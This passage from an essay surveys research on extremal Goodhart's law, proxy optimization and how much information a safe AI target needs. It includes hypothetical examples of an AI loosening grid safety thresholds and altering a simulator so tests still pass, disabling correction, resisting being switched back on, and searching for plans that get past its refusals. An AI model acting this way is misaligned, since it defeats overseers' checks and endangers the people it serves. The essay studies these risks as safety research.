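The results depend heavily on the assumption that the proxy always rates bad plans highest. If its ratings were unrelated to whether a plan was disastrous, the winning plan would be bad with probability e, no matter how many plans the system examined. If the proxy always rated bad plans lowest, the system would choose one only when all n plans were bad, which has probability e^n, so more search would make it safer. A real proxy probably overrates some bad plans and underrates others. If it rated a tenth of the bad plans highest and the rest lowest, the formula would still work with e/10 in place of e.

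The model also assumes the draws are independent. Reinforcement learning builds on whatever scored well before, so it can reach the bad plans much sooner if scores rise along the way to them. But it may never reach them if every path there leads through plans with low scores.

Severity is fixed too, so every disaster counts the same, and the model has no smaller failures that could warn people first.

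Finally, the model assumes that e stays the same as n grows. A more capable system may understand people better, which would lower e. But it may also think of kinds of plans that a weaker system could not, and bad plans may be more common among them. Carlsmith's reconstruction is about this second possibility. His optimizer searches a larger space, while the system in the model only draws more often from the same one, so the model may underestimate the danger from strong optimizers.

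### Grace's objection: noses and small errors

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts thinks that Yudkowsky's examples are very particular kinds of "slightly different", since each leaves out a whole value (*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, 2022). They show that value is "not resilient to having components of it moved to zero", in Grace's words, which doesn't imply much about smaller changes.

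Grace compares values with faces. A face without a nose doesn't look normal, but a program that has learned from photographs almost never leaves out the nose. A child drawing from memory might leave it out, just as a person writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom. Writing values down this way seemed closer to the plan in 2009 than it does now. Grace couldn't think of a slight error that would be catastrophic. For example, it is hard to see why the future would be worthless if an AI cared a little too much about satisfaction compared with joy.

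Moorhouse and MacAskill's model of value gives a partial answer. They treat the value of the future as the product of many factors, so if any factor is zero, the total is zero. One small error does little damage, as Grace says, but many small errors compound. With 50 factors at 95% each, the product is only 8%. This result depends on multiplying the factors. If value were their average, it would still be 95%. The 8% is also relative to the best future that people could achieve, so such a world might still be a good place to live. Moorhouse and MacAskill say their view isn't intuitively obvious. It implies that people should turn down many futures that seem wonderful, even if guaranteed, for a 60% chance of a near-perfect future and a 40% chance of extinction.

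The face example also leaves out optimization pressure. Grace once saw a generated face made of neon green goo, and guesses that developers could make such errors much rarer. Someone who looks at a few random faces will probably never see one. But if a system generated a million faces and kept the one a flawed judge rated highest, even a very rare error could be selected if the judge gave green goo high ratings. A commenter on Grace's earlier post *But exactly how complex and fragile?* similarly argued that a maximizer would search an AI's model of human morality for bugs to exploit. Strong optimization can also produce ordinary results, depending on what the system maximizes. The most probable output of a face generator, for example, is an ordinary face.

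Whether Grace's objection holds therefore depends on what kind of error training leaves behind. Errors that are small for every option are harmless, as Wentworth argued about approximation, so the combined view requires errors that are huge for a few rare options. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect large errors of this kind. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, paraphrases them as arguing that even if you know how training shaped a mind, you know little about what it will want outside the training conditions. Wentworth replied to Grace that "small" has no fixed meaning here, because two outcomes that seem almost the same to people may be far apart in the terms an AI uses, and vice versa.

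Grace also questioned whether a mistake would last. Yudkowsky's examples assume that the AI takes over suddenly and keeps its first values forever. If AI instead becomes a growing part of the economy, and people can still modify and replace it, the outcome depends on whether they correct it faster than its influence grows. *But exactly how complex and fragile?* points out that the world is already full of corporations, political processes and individuals whose aims differ from broad human values, and that laws and social pressure mostly keep them in check. This is an objection to premise 5. That premise would hold for a system that disables its undo button, so the strength of the objection depends partly on whether strong optimizers behave as Shah feared.

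### Carlsmith's objection: people as one another's disasters

Carlsmith noticed that the extremal Goodhart argument is not limited to AI. If a slight difference in values is enough to ruin the future under extreme optimization, then most people's ideal futures should be disastrous by other people's standards. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* (2024) describes a utilitarian and a Christian who both work to reduce poverty today. With much more power, the utilitarian might replace humans with efficient systems for producing pleasure, while the Christian might devote most resources to glorifying God. Each would consider the other's future a terrible loss.

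Carlsmith has friends who think endless repetition of an ideal experience would be fine. By Yudkowsky's standards, these friends would destroy nearly all value if they got their way. The utilitarians could also split into groups with slightly different definitions of perfect pleasure, and each group's universe would look worthless to the others. Carlsmith argues that this reasoning eventually implies a person could not trust even their own future self, whose values might shift after reading a book or falling in love, though he says Yudkowsky doesn't hold this conclusion.

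People might come to agree if they thought about their values for long enough. AI Impacts lists this as the main counterargument, but Carlsmith calls it a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. He is more interested in what stops people from ruining one another's futures now. Laws, rivals and limited resources keep anyone from becoming all-powerful ruler of the universe, so nobody has had to find out what their neighbor would do in that position. He writes that this makes the alignment problem start to look less like a problem of values and more like a problem of the balance of power.

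This fits the combined view, because ordinary people differ in their values but can apply little pressure and live among others who push back. The view also helps answer an objection from a reader of Carlsmith's essay, who argued that if every powerful being with different values makes the rest of us worse off, then population growth must be bad for us too. The reader doubted that life would be better with 800 million people on Earth than with 8 billion. But a larger population doesn't give any one person the power to reshape the world.

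However, the balance of power is only limited comfort, because AI might upset it and because, as Carlsmith points out, a world with many competing AIs could still go badly for people if none of the AIs cared about them. He also believes that many humans with unlimited power would do far better than an AI that turned everything into paperclips. If he is right, at least some small differences in values would not make the future worthless, and this might be true of some AIs' values as well.

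### Tolerances instead of perfect formulas

Wentworth wants True Names, which hold up under any amount of optimization pressure. Engineers rarely require that. One commenter under *Why Agent Foundations?* noted that engineers treat every number as a range, so "zero" leakage means zero within some tolerance. A thick enough lead wall can block a radio signal to within that tolerance, at least if no intelligent, resourceful adversary is trying to read the signal.

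The model supports this reply to Wentworth. A system that examines a million plans doesn't need a perfect proxy, because if one plan in 10 billion is disastrous, the chance that it examines a disastrous one is 0.01%. Only an unlimited search requires e to be exactly 0.

Engineers who design a bridge know roughly how much weight it will carry, and they can test the steel well beyond that. But nobody knows in advance how widely a powerful AI will search, and its successor will probably search more widely. The acceptable risk also depends on how bad failure would be. A 1% risk may be fine if the worst outcome is a useless answer, but not if it is human extinction.

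Engineers must also set the tolerance on the right quantity. With the leaking radio, a limit on mutual information would have capped how much each reading could reveal, while even the strictest limit on correlation would not have helped. Looking for True Names is therefore compatible with accepting tolerances, because engineers who have the right formula know what to keep small, even if they never get it to zero.

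In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Carlsmith accepts that extreme optimization for long-term goals that are not exactly right would make the world roughly worthless by human standards. He argues that developers should avoid giving AIs such goals and instead build AIs that follow instructions and refuse to take power, which he thinks leaves more room for error. Image classifiers can make mistakes on manipulated pictures that wouldn't fool a person, yet they are reliable enough for many uses. Similarly, an AI with strange motives would be safe if it refused in every dangerous situation it actually met.

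The model's formula applies here too. If an AI gets 1,000 chances to seize power and fails to refuse one time in a million, the chance of at least one failure is about 0.1%. That standard is far easier to meet than keeping disastrous plans out of a search through ten million. But the advantage disappears if the AI searches for a harmful plan that its refusals don't cover, because every plan it considers is another chance to get past them. Alignment researchers call this the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem, and Carlsmith concedes that his proposal doesn't solve it. He is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that refusal could work, but he thinks relying on it would be extremely dangerous in AIs that are smarter than people and have strange motives.

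## How small a mismatch is enough

Grace could not think of a slight error in an AI's values that would be catastrophic. But according to the entry *Goodhart's Curse* on Arbital, a website that explains mathematics and AI alignment, powerful optimization is liable to "blow up anything we'd regard as an error" in the target. Researchers have tested this claim mathematically on proxies that leave out something people value and on proxies that measure the right thing with some error.

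### Leaving something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the state of the world as a list of features, with a number for how much there is of each. Their model makes five assumptions:

- People value every feature, so more of any one is better if the rest stay the same.
- Every feature uses up part of a fixed budget, and more of it uses up more.
- Each feature has a lowest possible level.
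- The proxy depends on only some of the features, and rises whenever one of those rises.
- The optimizer keeps changing the world, within the budget, until the proxy is as high as it can get.

They proved that if this process settles down, every feature missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible level. Suppose an omitted feature were still above its minimum. The optimizer could lower it slightly, which would free part of the budget without affecting the proxy. It could then use that part of the budget to increase a feature the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, so the proxy can't have been at its maximum.

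The proof works for any number of omitted features, no matter how much people care about them. If designers include 999 features out of 1,000, the last one still falls as low as it can go. Completing the list is also hard. According to *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a target that is safe for a sufficiently capable agent could take an astronomical number of bits to specify.

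Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of the levels of these four attributes. The squares of the levels can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and the limited space on a screen. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. As the system optimizes the proxy, true value rises at first, then levels off and falls.

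For example, suppose that revenue and engagement start at 2 each, diversity and well-being start at 6.8 each, and no level can go below 0. True value is then 17.6. As the system shifts budget towards the proxy, true value rises to its maximum of 20, when all four features are at 5. If the system keeps going until diversity and well-being reach 0, revenue and engagement reach 7.07 and true value drops to 14.1. True value falls fastest at the end, losing 12% as revenue and engagement rise from 7 to 7.07, which improves the proxy by only 1%.

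The shift helps at the start because the community has plenty of well-being and little revenue. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's sensitivity as the extra true value gained by putting a little more of the budget into it. At the start, revenue has more than three times the sensitivity of well-being. They proved that if the proxy contains the features with the highest sensitivities, and the optimizer wastes nothing, a small enough improvement in the proxy also increases true value. An incomplete proxy can therefore be a good guide for small changes, and a tester who checked only those would approve it.

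The model can't represent features that support each other, because it assumes every improvement uses up budget. In practice, a company that maximizes revenue may look after its workers' health because sick workers bring in less. An omitted feature that helps the proxy in this way has some protection, but only while the gain to the proxy justifies the resources spent on the feature.

### Whether the minimum is bad

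The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), accepts the theorem but points out that it doesn't by itself show harm, because a feature's minimum may not be so bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had already dealt with this by adding a condition, which Neth calls Compactness. It holds if, for every level of true value, the set of states within the budget that reach at least that level is closed and bounded. Roughly, if you keep changing the world in one direction, you eventually run out of budget or fall below that level.

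Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, under Compactness, optimizing any incomplete proxy pushes true value below any given level if some omitted feature can fall far enough.

Neth's main example has two features, x and y, which could be happiness and beauty. Neither can go below 0, and the budget is:

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

True value is x + y, but y, beauty, is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone. The best achievable state has x and y both at 3.32, for a true value of 6.64. The proxy is highest at y = 0, where 2^x can be at most 19, so x and the true value are both about 4.25.

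Suppose the world starts at x = 3 and y = 3. This uses only 16 of the 20 units, so an optimizer can raise x for a while without touching y. The model doesn't fix the route, but this is the path of an optimizer that uses up the spare budget before it cuts anything:

| x (the proxy) | y | Budget used | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 16 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 20 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 20 | 6 |
| 4.2 | 0.7 | 20 | 4.9 |
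| 4.25 | 0 | 20 | 4.25 |

Optimization has reduced true value from 6 to 4.25. If the world starts at x = 2 and y = 2 instead, true value rises from 4 to the same 4.25, so people end up slightly better off. Stopping at x = 4 with y unchanged would have left them even better off, with a true value of 6.

Compactness holds in this example whichever starting point people have, so it can't explain why one world gets worse and the other gets better. Neth concludes that compactness is too weak. The theorem guarantees harm only if an omitted feature can fall far enough, and here y stops at 0. If y could fall to −100, the optimizer would push it there, raising the proxy x from 4.25 to 4.32 while true value dropped to about −96.

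Neth also considers Compactness too strong, because it excludes every measure of value that has a floor. Suppose people measure value by 1/(1 + e^−(x + y)), which always lies between 0 and 1. They rank all outcomes as before, and maximizing x still takes them from (3,3) to a worse state. But Compactness now fails, since no state has a value below 0. Some reasonable views of value surely limit how bad things can get, and proxies can still fail on those views.

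Neth replaces Compactness with two conditions:

- Minimal Balance: in every best affordable state, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum.
- Actual Balance: some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and every affordable state in which it is at its minimum is worse than the present one.

If Minimal Balance holds, maximizing the proxy never leads to the best state. If Actual Balance holds, maximizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than they are today. Minimal Balance holds from both starting points in the example, because y is 3.32 in the best state. Actual Balance holds only from (3,3), where the present value of 6 is higher than the value of any state with y = 0. From (2,2), the present value is 4, which is lower than the 4.25 possible with y = 0.

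Neth illustrates Actual Balance with a university department that measures research success by its number of publications. At first the pressure to publish may help. Later the department floods journals with variations of the same paper, and no number of worthless papers can make up for the loss of all significance.

Actual Balance is a better explanation than Compactness, and it requires less, because people only have to rank outcomes, not say how much better one is than another. However, the conclusion now depends mostly on an assumption about values. The theorem guarantees that the optimizer minimizes the missing feature, and Actual Balance adds the assumption that a world without that feature is worse than today's. This is easy to accept for human freedom and much harder for the number of printed newspapers, even though the list omits only one feature in either case.

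Neth also gives an example in which omitting something people value from the proxy does no harm. The budget is x + y ≤ 5, true value is x + 2y and the proxy is y. The optimizer spends the whole budget on y and leaves x at 0. This is also the best possible state for people, because a unit of y is worth twice as much as a unit of x and uses the same amount of the budget.

All of these results concern where optimization ends up and leave open how soon it gets there. Neth concedes that predicting failure in the short run would require much more specific assumptions about the optimizer.

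### Wrong weights

A proxy can also include every feature but weight some of them wrongly, which is closer to Grace's example of an AI that cares a little too much about satisfaction compared with joy. Suppose the proxy in Neth's budget example is 1.1x + y, which overrates x by 10%. The optimizer then chooses x = 3.39 and y = 3.25, and people lose 0.05% of the best possible true value. If the proxy gives x twice the weight it should have, they lose 2.6%. If it leaves out y, they lose 36%.

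Grace's intuition is right in this model. Overrating x doesn't lead to a world containing only x, because each further unit of x uses twice as much of the budget as the one before, so y soon becomes the better use of the budget. The error is also small for every state the budget allows, which was Wentworth's condition for a harmless approximation.

The optimizer can also eliminate a feature that the proxy includes but underweights. With the proxy x + wy, the optimizer pushes y to 0 whenever the weight w is below 1/19, or about 0.05. So if designers include beauty but give it a twentieth of its proper weight, the result is the same as if they had left it out.

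### The tails of the error

The omitted-feature results describe a proxy that always errs in the same direction. Many real proxies are noisy instead, like a reviewer who overrates some proposals and underrates others. In *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* (2023), Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa prove what happens under strong selection on such a proxy. They treat the proxy score as true value V plus an independent error X. A selector accepts only options that score above a threshold t, and optimization pressure grows as t rises.

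In the favorable case, the error X has light tails. Thomas and Kwa require the ratio P(X > t + 1) ÷ P(X > t) to shrink to 0 as t grows, so that each further step is ever less likely. This is true of a normal distribution, where fewer than 1% of the values at least 4 standard deviations above the average are also more than 5 above it. The expected true value of the accepted options then rises without limit, provided true value itself has no upper limit. An enormous error is so improbable that a very high score is more likely to combine a fairly large error with a fairly high true value.

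In the unfavorable case, the error X is heavy-tailed and the true value V has a tail light enough that t^p × P(V > t) ÷ P(X > t) approaches 0 as t grows, for some p greater than 1. A huge score then usually reflects a huge error, so as the threshold rises, the expected true value of the accepted options falls back toward the average of all options.

Two proxies can look equally good and differ completely in this respect. For example, true value is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each proxy's error has a variance of 0.75. One error is also normally distributed. The other is always at least 1, and its chance of exceeding any larger number x is 1/x³, so it exceeds 10 once in 1,000 cases. Both proxies have a correlation of 0.76 with true value.

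| Share of options accepted | Expected true value, normal error | Expected true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 31% | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 3% | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 0.1% | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.0001% | 3.7 | 0.03 |

Someone who accepts the top tenth of options would have no reason to prefer one proxy to the other, but at the top millionth, one proxy would give excellent options and the other nearly average ones.

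However, independent error can't make the result worse than a random choice. For any given size of error, the threshold excludes only options whose true value is too low, so the remaining options are at least as good on average as the full set. Since this is true for every size of error, it is also true when all sizes are combined.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak version of Goodhart's law, in which more optimization is useless, from a strong version, in which it does harm. They show both with a true value spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the error follows an exponential distribution, true value rises with selection and then levels off. If the error follows a power law, which has a much heavier tail, true value rises and then falls back to 0.5, the average of all options.

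True value falls in the power-law case because large errors tend to overshoot the threshold. With a threshold of 10 and one such error distribution, options with a true value of 1 need at least 9 points of error to be accepted. Those that are accepted average 13.5 points of error, which gives them an average proxy score of 14.5. Accepted options with no true value average 15, so the worse options score higher on average among those accepted.

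Authors draw the line between weak and strong in different places. Majka and El-Mhamdi call a case "strong" only if true value falls to its minimum, and count a return to the average as weak. Their line is more useful for safety, because losing the benefit of selection is a much smaller problem than ending up worse off than with no selection.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also give a rule of thumb for how selective people can be when the error has a heavy tail and true value has a limited range. If the correlation between proxy and true value is ρ, accepting a smaller share than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. The limit is about the top half at a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% at 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is too cautious for the example in the table, where true value has no upper limit and selection keeps helping until about the top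 tenth.

### Errors that depend on true value

Optimization can do active harm when rating errors are related to true value, even if raters are right on average. In a simplified version of an example from *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, 999 plans in 1,000 are worth 1, and reviewers rate them correctly. The remaining plan is worth −100, and reviewers are equally likely to rate plans of this kind 200 points too high or too low. Their average error is zero for both good and bad plans. Someone who draws ten plans and picks the highest-rated one has a 0.5% chance of choosing a bad plan. With 10,000 plans, the chance is over 99%, because one plan in 2,000 is bad but rated 100.

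Testers might notice that the reviewers are less reliable about bad plans. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case that is harder to detect. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value. The only difference is that its tail is slightly thicker for worse options. Under strong enough selection, expected true value still falls without limit. Measuring the average size of the error at each level would not reveal the problem.

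Making a proxy more accurate can make the outcome worse. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes a true value with a standard deviation of 1 and a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2. If the error is independent of the true value, the expected true value of the accepted options rises without limit as the proxy threshold rises, and it is about 2 for options with a proxy score above 10. Now suppose someone removes the error for every option whose true value is above 1 or below −1. The new proxy is more accurate, but the expected true value of the accepted options can no longer rise without limit.

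Selection now gives worse results, even though the error shrank for some options and grew for none, because the best options can no longer be overestimated. An option with a true value of 3 now scores exactly 3. To score 10 without error, an option would need a true value of 10, which is far less likely than an ordinary option with a very large error. Nearly all the options above the threshold therefore have a true value below 1.

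Making the error's tail lighter can also lower the expected true value. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's case, large errors go together with small true values, and increasing the parameter b makes the error's tail lighter. If the smallest possible error is 1, expected true value is roughly 1/m^(b−1) for a high threshold m. At m = 10, this is 0.01 for b = 3 and 0.001 for b = 4. With the lighter tail, an error large enough to reach the threshold occurs only when true value is even closer to zero.

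These constructions show that such failures are possible, but not how common they are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a somewhat more realistic case, in which a user watches 100 recommendations and their taste drifts towards whatever the algorithm has already shown. The developers know the user's original taste but greatly underestimate the drift. In a sample of 100,000 algorithms, the developers' measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's real satisfaction. The best algorithm for the user scored 56,539 on satisfaction, while the one that scored highest on the developers' measure achieved 986, less than 2% of that.

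El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard this as compelling evidence. Much of the loss also comes from their formula for satisfaction, in which a recommendation that misses the user's taste by only 0.01 gives about a tenth of the satisfaction of a perfect one. Still, the mechanism is plausible, because tests on past data can't show how an algorithm will change the people who use it.

Kwa and colleagues give some evidence that errors linked to true value matter for language models. They examined two open reward models, and the larger one's scores for 16,000 chatbot answers were close to a normal distribution, which suggests light-tailed error. If this error were also independent of true value, optimization should have kept helping. But when Gao and colleagues optimized hard against reward models, true value fell. Kwa and colleagues think error and true value are probably related, perhaps because whatever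 earns an answer an undeserved high score also makes it worse. They admit that a more powerful search might still find heavy tails, or that the reward models at OpenAI, where Gao's team worked, might have had them. They also proved that a penalty on KL divergence can't be relied on to prevent failure when the error is heavy-tailed.

### What the target competes for

A shared budget is one reason errors can be worst for the worst options, which the tail theorems don't explain. In Neth's example, the proxy is x and the true value is x + y, so the error (proxy minus true value) is −y. The proxy overrates a state most when y is lowest, and moving budget from y to x raises both the proxy and the error. The largest possible error is 0 if y can't go below 0, and 100 if y can fall to −100. The lower limit on an omitted feature therefore matters here in the same way that tail length matters for a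 noisy proxy.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) gives two reasons to consider the strong form of Goodhart's law a plausible default for general-purpose AI. The first is that nobody can write down the true goal, so nobody can check the tail of the error in advance. But ignorance about the tail doesn't make the worst case likely. The second, more persuasive reason is that human preferences have many dimensions, and the error can grow along any dimension that the proxy leaves free.

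Whether it grows depends on whether the optimizer can gain by sacrificing that dimension. In the example that starts at (2,2), an optimizer can double x from 2 to 4 using only spare budget, leaving y at 2. A weak optimizer that got no further would do no harm, but a stronger one with the same proxy would use up the spare budget and then reduce y to increase x further.

A chess program's target omits almost everything people value, which makes it a far more incomplete proxy than any in these models. The program is harmless because it needs only a few seconds of computing to win, and nobody needs those seconds for anything else. A recommendation system has a much more complete target but competes directly for its users' time. With the same target, the chess program would become dangerous if it could improve its play by taking over other people's computers and the electricity that runs them.

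## How much information a safe target would need

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026), Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy derived a figure for how much information a safe target would need, which the theorems about omitted features don't provide. In their model, concept mismatch shrinks as the proxy carries more information about the true goal. Optimization pressure is the agent's ability to bring about whatever scores highest on the proxy.

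An outcome in this model is everything the agent will observe from now on. For a coding agent, that includes future requests, data and test logs. The true goal gives each outcome a value of at most 1. The environment determines how likely each outcome is under each policy, or way of behaving. The designers choose the proxy once. The agent then learns the environment perfectly and follows the policy with the highest expected proxy score.

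### Acting in ignorance

The model compares two ways of acting without knowing what people want. One is to choose the policy that looks best based on prior beliefs alone. For example, an agent that maintains software for a power grid might make random edits. Engineers would reject nearly all of them, so the grid would keep running about as well as before.

The other is to choose a target in ignorance and give it to a fully capable agent. For instance, the agent might try to make the letter q appear in the grid's logs as often as possible. It would succeed, but would have no reason to prefer outcomes in which hospitals have electricity.

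Marklund and colleagues call the expected true value of the ignorant policy the "contemporary value" and that of the ignorant target the "primordial value." The first name refers to the world as people have made it, and the second to the world before they improved it. If the contemporary value is much higher than the primordial value, random behavior is fairly safe but skilled pursuit of an arbitrary target is not, so Marklund and colleagues attribute catastrophe to competence rather than incompetence.

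A more realistic target for the grid agent would reward few outages and good results in simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold and triggers a protective shutdown. A competent agent could therefore reduce outages by loosening the thresholds, then alter the simulator so that the software still passes the tests. This would leave the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout. Designers could rule out this trick once they knew about it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are far too many possible tricks to list in advance.

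This picture is consistent with the earlier model, in which only one plan in a million was disastrous, because that figure is a share of plans, not of outcomes. Most random edits to the software don't affect the grid, even though most of the states a skilled agent could put the grid in would be terrible.

The claim about competence is conditional, though. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) acknowledge in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that random actions could do great damage in some environments. For example, someone could cause a disaster by pressing random buttons in a missile silo, without any skill. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also separates accidents in which a system successfully optimizes a bad criterion from accidents in which it carries out its task poorly, and the theorem covers only the first kind.

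### The bound

The theorem depends on attainability, which is the highest probability of a given outcome that an agent could achieve if it knew the environment. Since designers don't know the environment, they have to average this probability over the environments they consider possible. An outcome that the agent could guarantee in one environment out of a million, and that is impossible in the rest, has an expected attainability of one in a million.

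Theorem 1 says that if the agent's expected true value is to reach a safety threshold v, the proxy must carry at least this much information about the true goal:

information ≥ (1 ÷ a) × [v × log₂(v/b) + (1 − v) × log₂((1 − v)/(1 − b))]

Here, a is the expected attainability of the most attainable outcome. The baseline term b is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true value that an ignorant target would produce. The expression in square brackets is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities v and b. The information is the mutual information between the proxy and the true goal. Designers need a lot of it here, whereas Wentworth's engineers should have limited mutual information in their leaking radio.

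If the safety threshold is 0.5 and the baseline term is 0.001, the first part of the bracket is 0.5 × log₂ 500, or 4.48, and the second is −0.50, so the total is about 4 bits. If the most attainable outcome has an expected attainability of one in a million, a safe proxy needs about 4 million bits, rising to about 4 billion if that attainability is one in a billion.

| Baseline term | Value of the bracket | Bits needed, attainability 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion |
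|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 700 | 700,000 | 700 million |
| 0.01 | 2.3 | 2,300 | 2.3 million | 2.3 billion |
| 0.001 | 4.0 | 4,000 | 4 million | 4 billion |
| 0.000001 | 9.0 | 9,000 | 9 million | 9 billion |

The information a safe target needs a little more than doubles when good outcomes become a thousand times rarer, going from a baseline of 0.001 to 0.000001, but it grows a thousandfold when outcomes become a thousand times less attainable.

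### The contingency plan

Attainability matters so much because designers have to prepare for every environment the agent might meet. Imagine a million locked rooms, each containing a huge number of boxes. One box in a thousand is safe to open. Someone writes instructions that rank the boxes, and then an agent enters a random room and opens its highest-ranked box.

Pointing out a safe box in one room takes about 10 bits, since 2 to the tenth power is roughly 1,000. If being right half the time is enough, the minimum falls to about 4 bits. But the writer doesn't know which room the agent will enter, so the instructions must cover all of them. At 4 bits each, a million rooms take about 4 million bits. Marklund and colleagues describe such instructions as a contingency plan. Knowing one safe outcome is useless if the agent can't reach it, so the target has to rank a safe outcome highest among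 whichever outcomes turn out to be possible.

Suppose the instructions cover only a thousand rooms. In almost all the other rooms, the agent will choose a box without regard to safety, and 999 times out of 1,000 it will be a bad one. This is the weak version of Goodhart's law, in which the outcome falls back to the average. Here that would be catastrophic, because people have spent centuries making the world much better than an average outcome.

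### The right amount of pressure

Limiting how hard the agent optimizes can make even a very uninformative target useful. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' Law. In their model, the agent starts by giving equal probability to all the policies that look best without any information. It then shifts probability towards policies with higher expected proxy scores. The rule for this shift is the same as in the railway junction example, except that the optimization pressure is written λ instead of k.

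By Theorem 3, for any information limit above zero, there is a proxy within that limit and a positive λ that together give a higher expected true value than the best policy chosen in ignorance. The only condition is that the policies that looked equally good in advance might differ in true value.

The proof uses a proxy made of a small multiple of the true goal plus a lot of random noise. For example, suppose true values lie between 0 and 1, and the proxy is a tenth of the true value plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. It then carries less than 0.002 bits about any one outcome. With weak pressure, the noise raises the probability of good and bad policies equally on average, while the small true signal favors good ones. The expected gain per unit of pressure is at first:

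0.1 × variance of true value among the starting policies

If the true values of those policies have a standard deviation of 0.2, this is 0.004 per unit of λ.

A gain that small may not be worth much. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists, so a particular proxy with the same amount of information could be harmful from the start. It also doesn't give designers a way to find the right λ without measuring the true goal. Developers already limit optimization pressure, for instance by penalizing distance from a starting model or stopping training early.

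### Whether the number of bits is large

Four million bits is 500 kilobytes, about the plain text of a novel. Four billion bits is 500 megabytes, which fits on a compact disc. A training set of 30 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process, contains about 5 × 10¹⁴ bits if each token takes 16 bits. That is more than 100,000 times the four billion bits that fit on the disc.

Most of this data has little to do with what people value, and only the information that ends up in the target counts. People's ratings are more relevant but much scarcer. Choosing the better of two answers provides at most one bit, so 4 billion bits would take at least 4 billion comparisons. Still, these quantities don't make a safe target look impossible.

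Marklund and colleagues give a much larger estimate for their coding agent. They suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. A million outcomes at one terabyte each would take 8 × 10¹⁸ bits, more than 16,000 times the size of the training set above. Today's models can store far less, since a trillion parameters at 16 bits each take up only 2 terabytes.

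However, the theorem only requires designers to have enough information to find a safe outcome, not to specify every detail of it. For the bracket in Theorem 1 to reach a terabyte with a threshold of 0.5, the baseline term would have to be about 1 in 2^(16 trillion). Safe futures may be that rare among all possible sequences of data, but if most of the detail in a log makes no difference to anyone, a huge number of logs are equally safe, and finding one takes far fewer bits.

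### Outcomes that resemble each other

The estimate depends even more on the assumption that the values of different outcomes are independent. Under that assumption, learning that one future is wonderful would provide no information about another that differs only in the time stamp on one log entry. Human values are not independent in this way, since someone who wants the lights to stay on doesn't need to say so separately for every possible log.

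Theorem 2 partly addresses this problem by sorting outcomes into groups. All outcomes in a group have the same value, and the values of different groups are independent. The bound has the same form, but *a* is now the probability that a capable agent could reach the group, again averaged over environments. In the rooms example, the instructions could say that every blue box is safe.

Whether this helps depends on which outcomes share a group. For example, a group might contain a million outcomes, each attainable in one environment out of a million. If all of them are attainable in the same environments, the group is no easier to reach than a single outcome, and the bound stays at 4 million bits. If they are attainable independently, the agent can reach at least one of them 63% of the time, and the bound drops to about 6 bits.

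Marklund and colleagues expect something closer to the first case, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. This is reasonable for outcomes that are physically similar, but people often care about features that very different outcomes share. A city can keep its lights on with gas, wind or nuclear power, so the group of outcomes in which the lights work may be attainable almost everywhere. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is one reason to think AIs might learn groups like these.

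However, a bound of 6 bits would mean only that this theorem no longer ruled out a short description. Six bits might still not be enough. The groups must also be known in advance, and if designers and the agent sort outcomes into those groups differently, the sorting reintroduces the concept mismatch.

The theorem also assumes that every outcome looks equally promising before anyone considers the true goal. Designers usually know more than that. For example, they can guess that if the agent promptly switches itself off, the future will be about as good as the present. A target that rewarded switching off might therefore need very little information to be safe. But it would be useless, and a strong optimizer might take drastic steps to make sure nobody switched it on again.

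### How likely a bad target is

Cross and colleagues studied a similar problem without assuming independent values. In one version of their model, the world varies continuously, and training guarantees that the AI's values rarely differ from human values by more than a small tolerance. They proved that there is always a value function that meets this guarantee but leads to the worst possible state under unlimited optimization. To construct one, they add a spike to human values at the state people like least. The spike is narrow enough to meet the guarantee, but a strong enough optimizer ends up in that state.

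This result holds no matter how strict the test is, but it shows only that such a function exists. Cross and colleagues concede that the spike isn't natural and that training may be unlikely to produce one. The bound in Theorem 1 is stronger in this respect because it concerns expected value. If every outcome is worth either 0 or 1 and the proxy has too little information to reach a threshold of 0.5, the chance of a good outcome is below one half.

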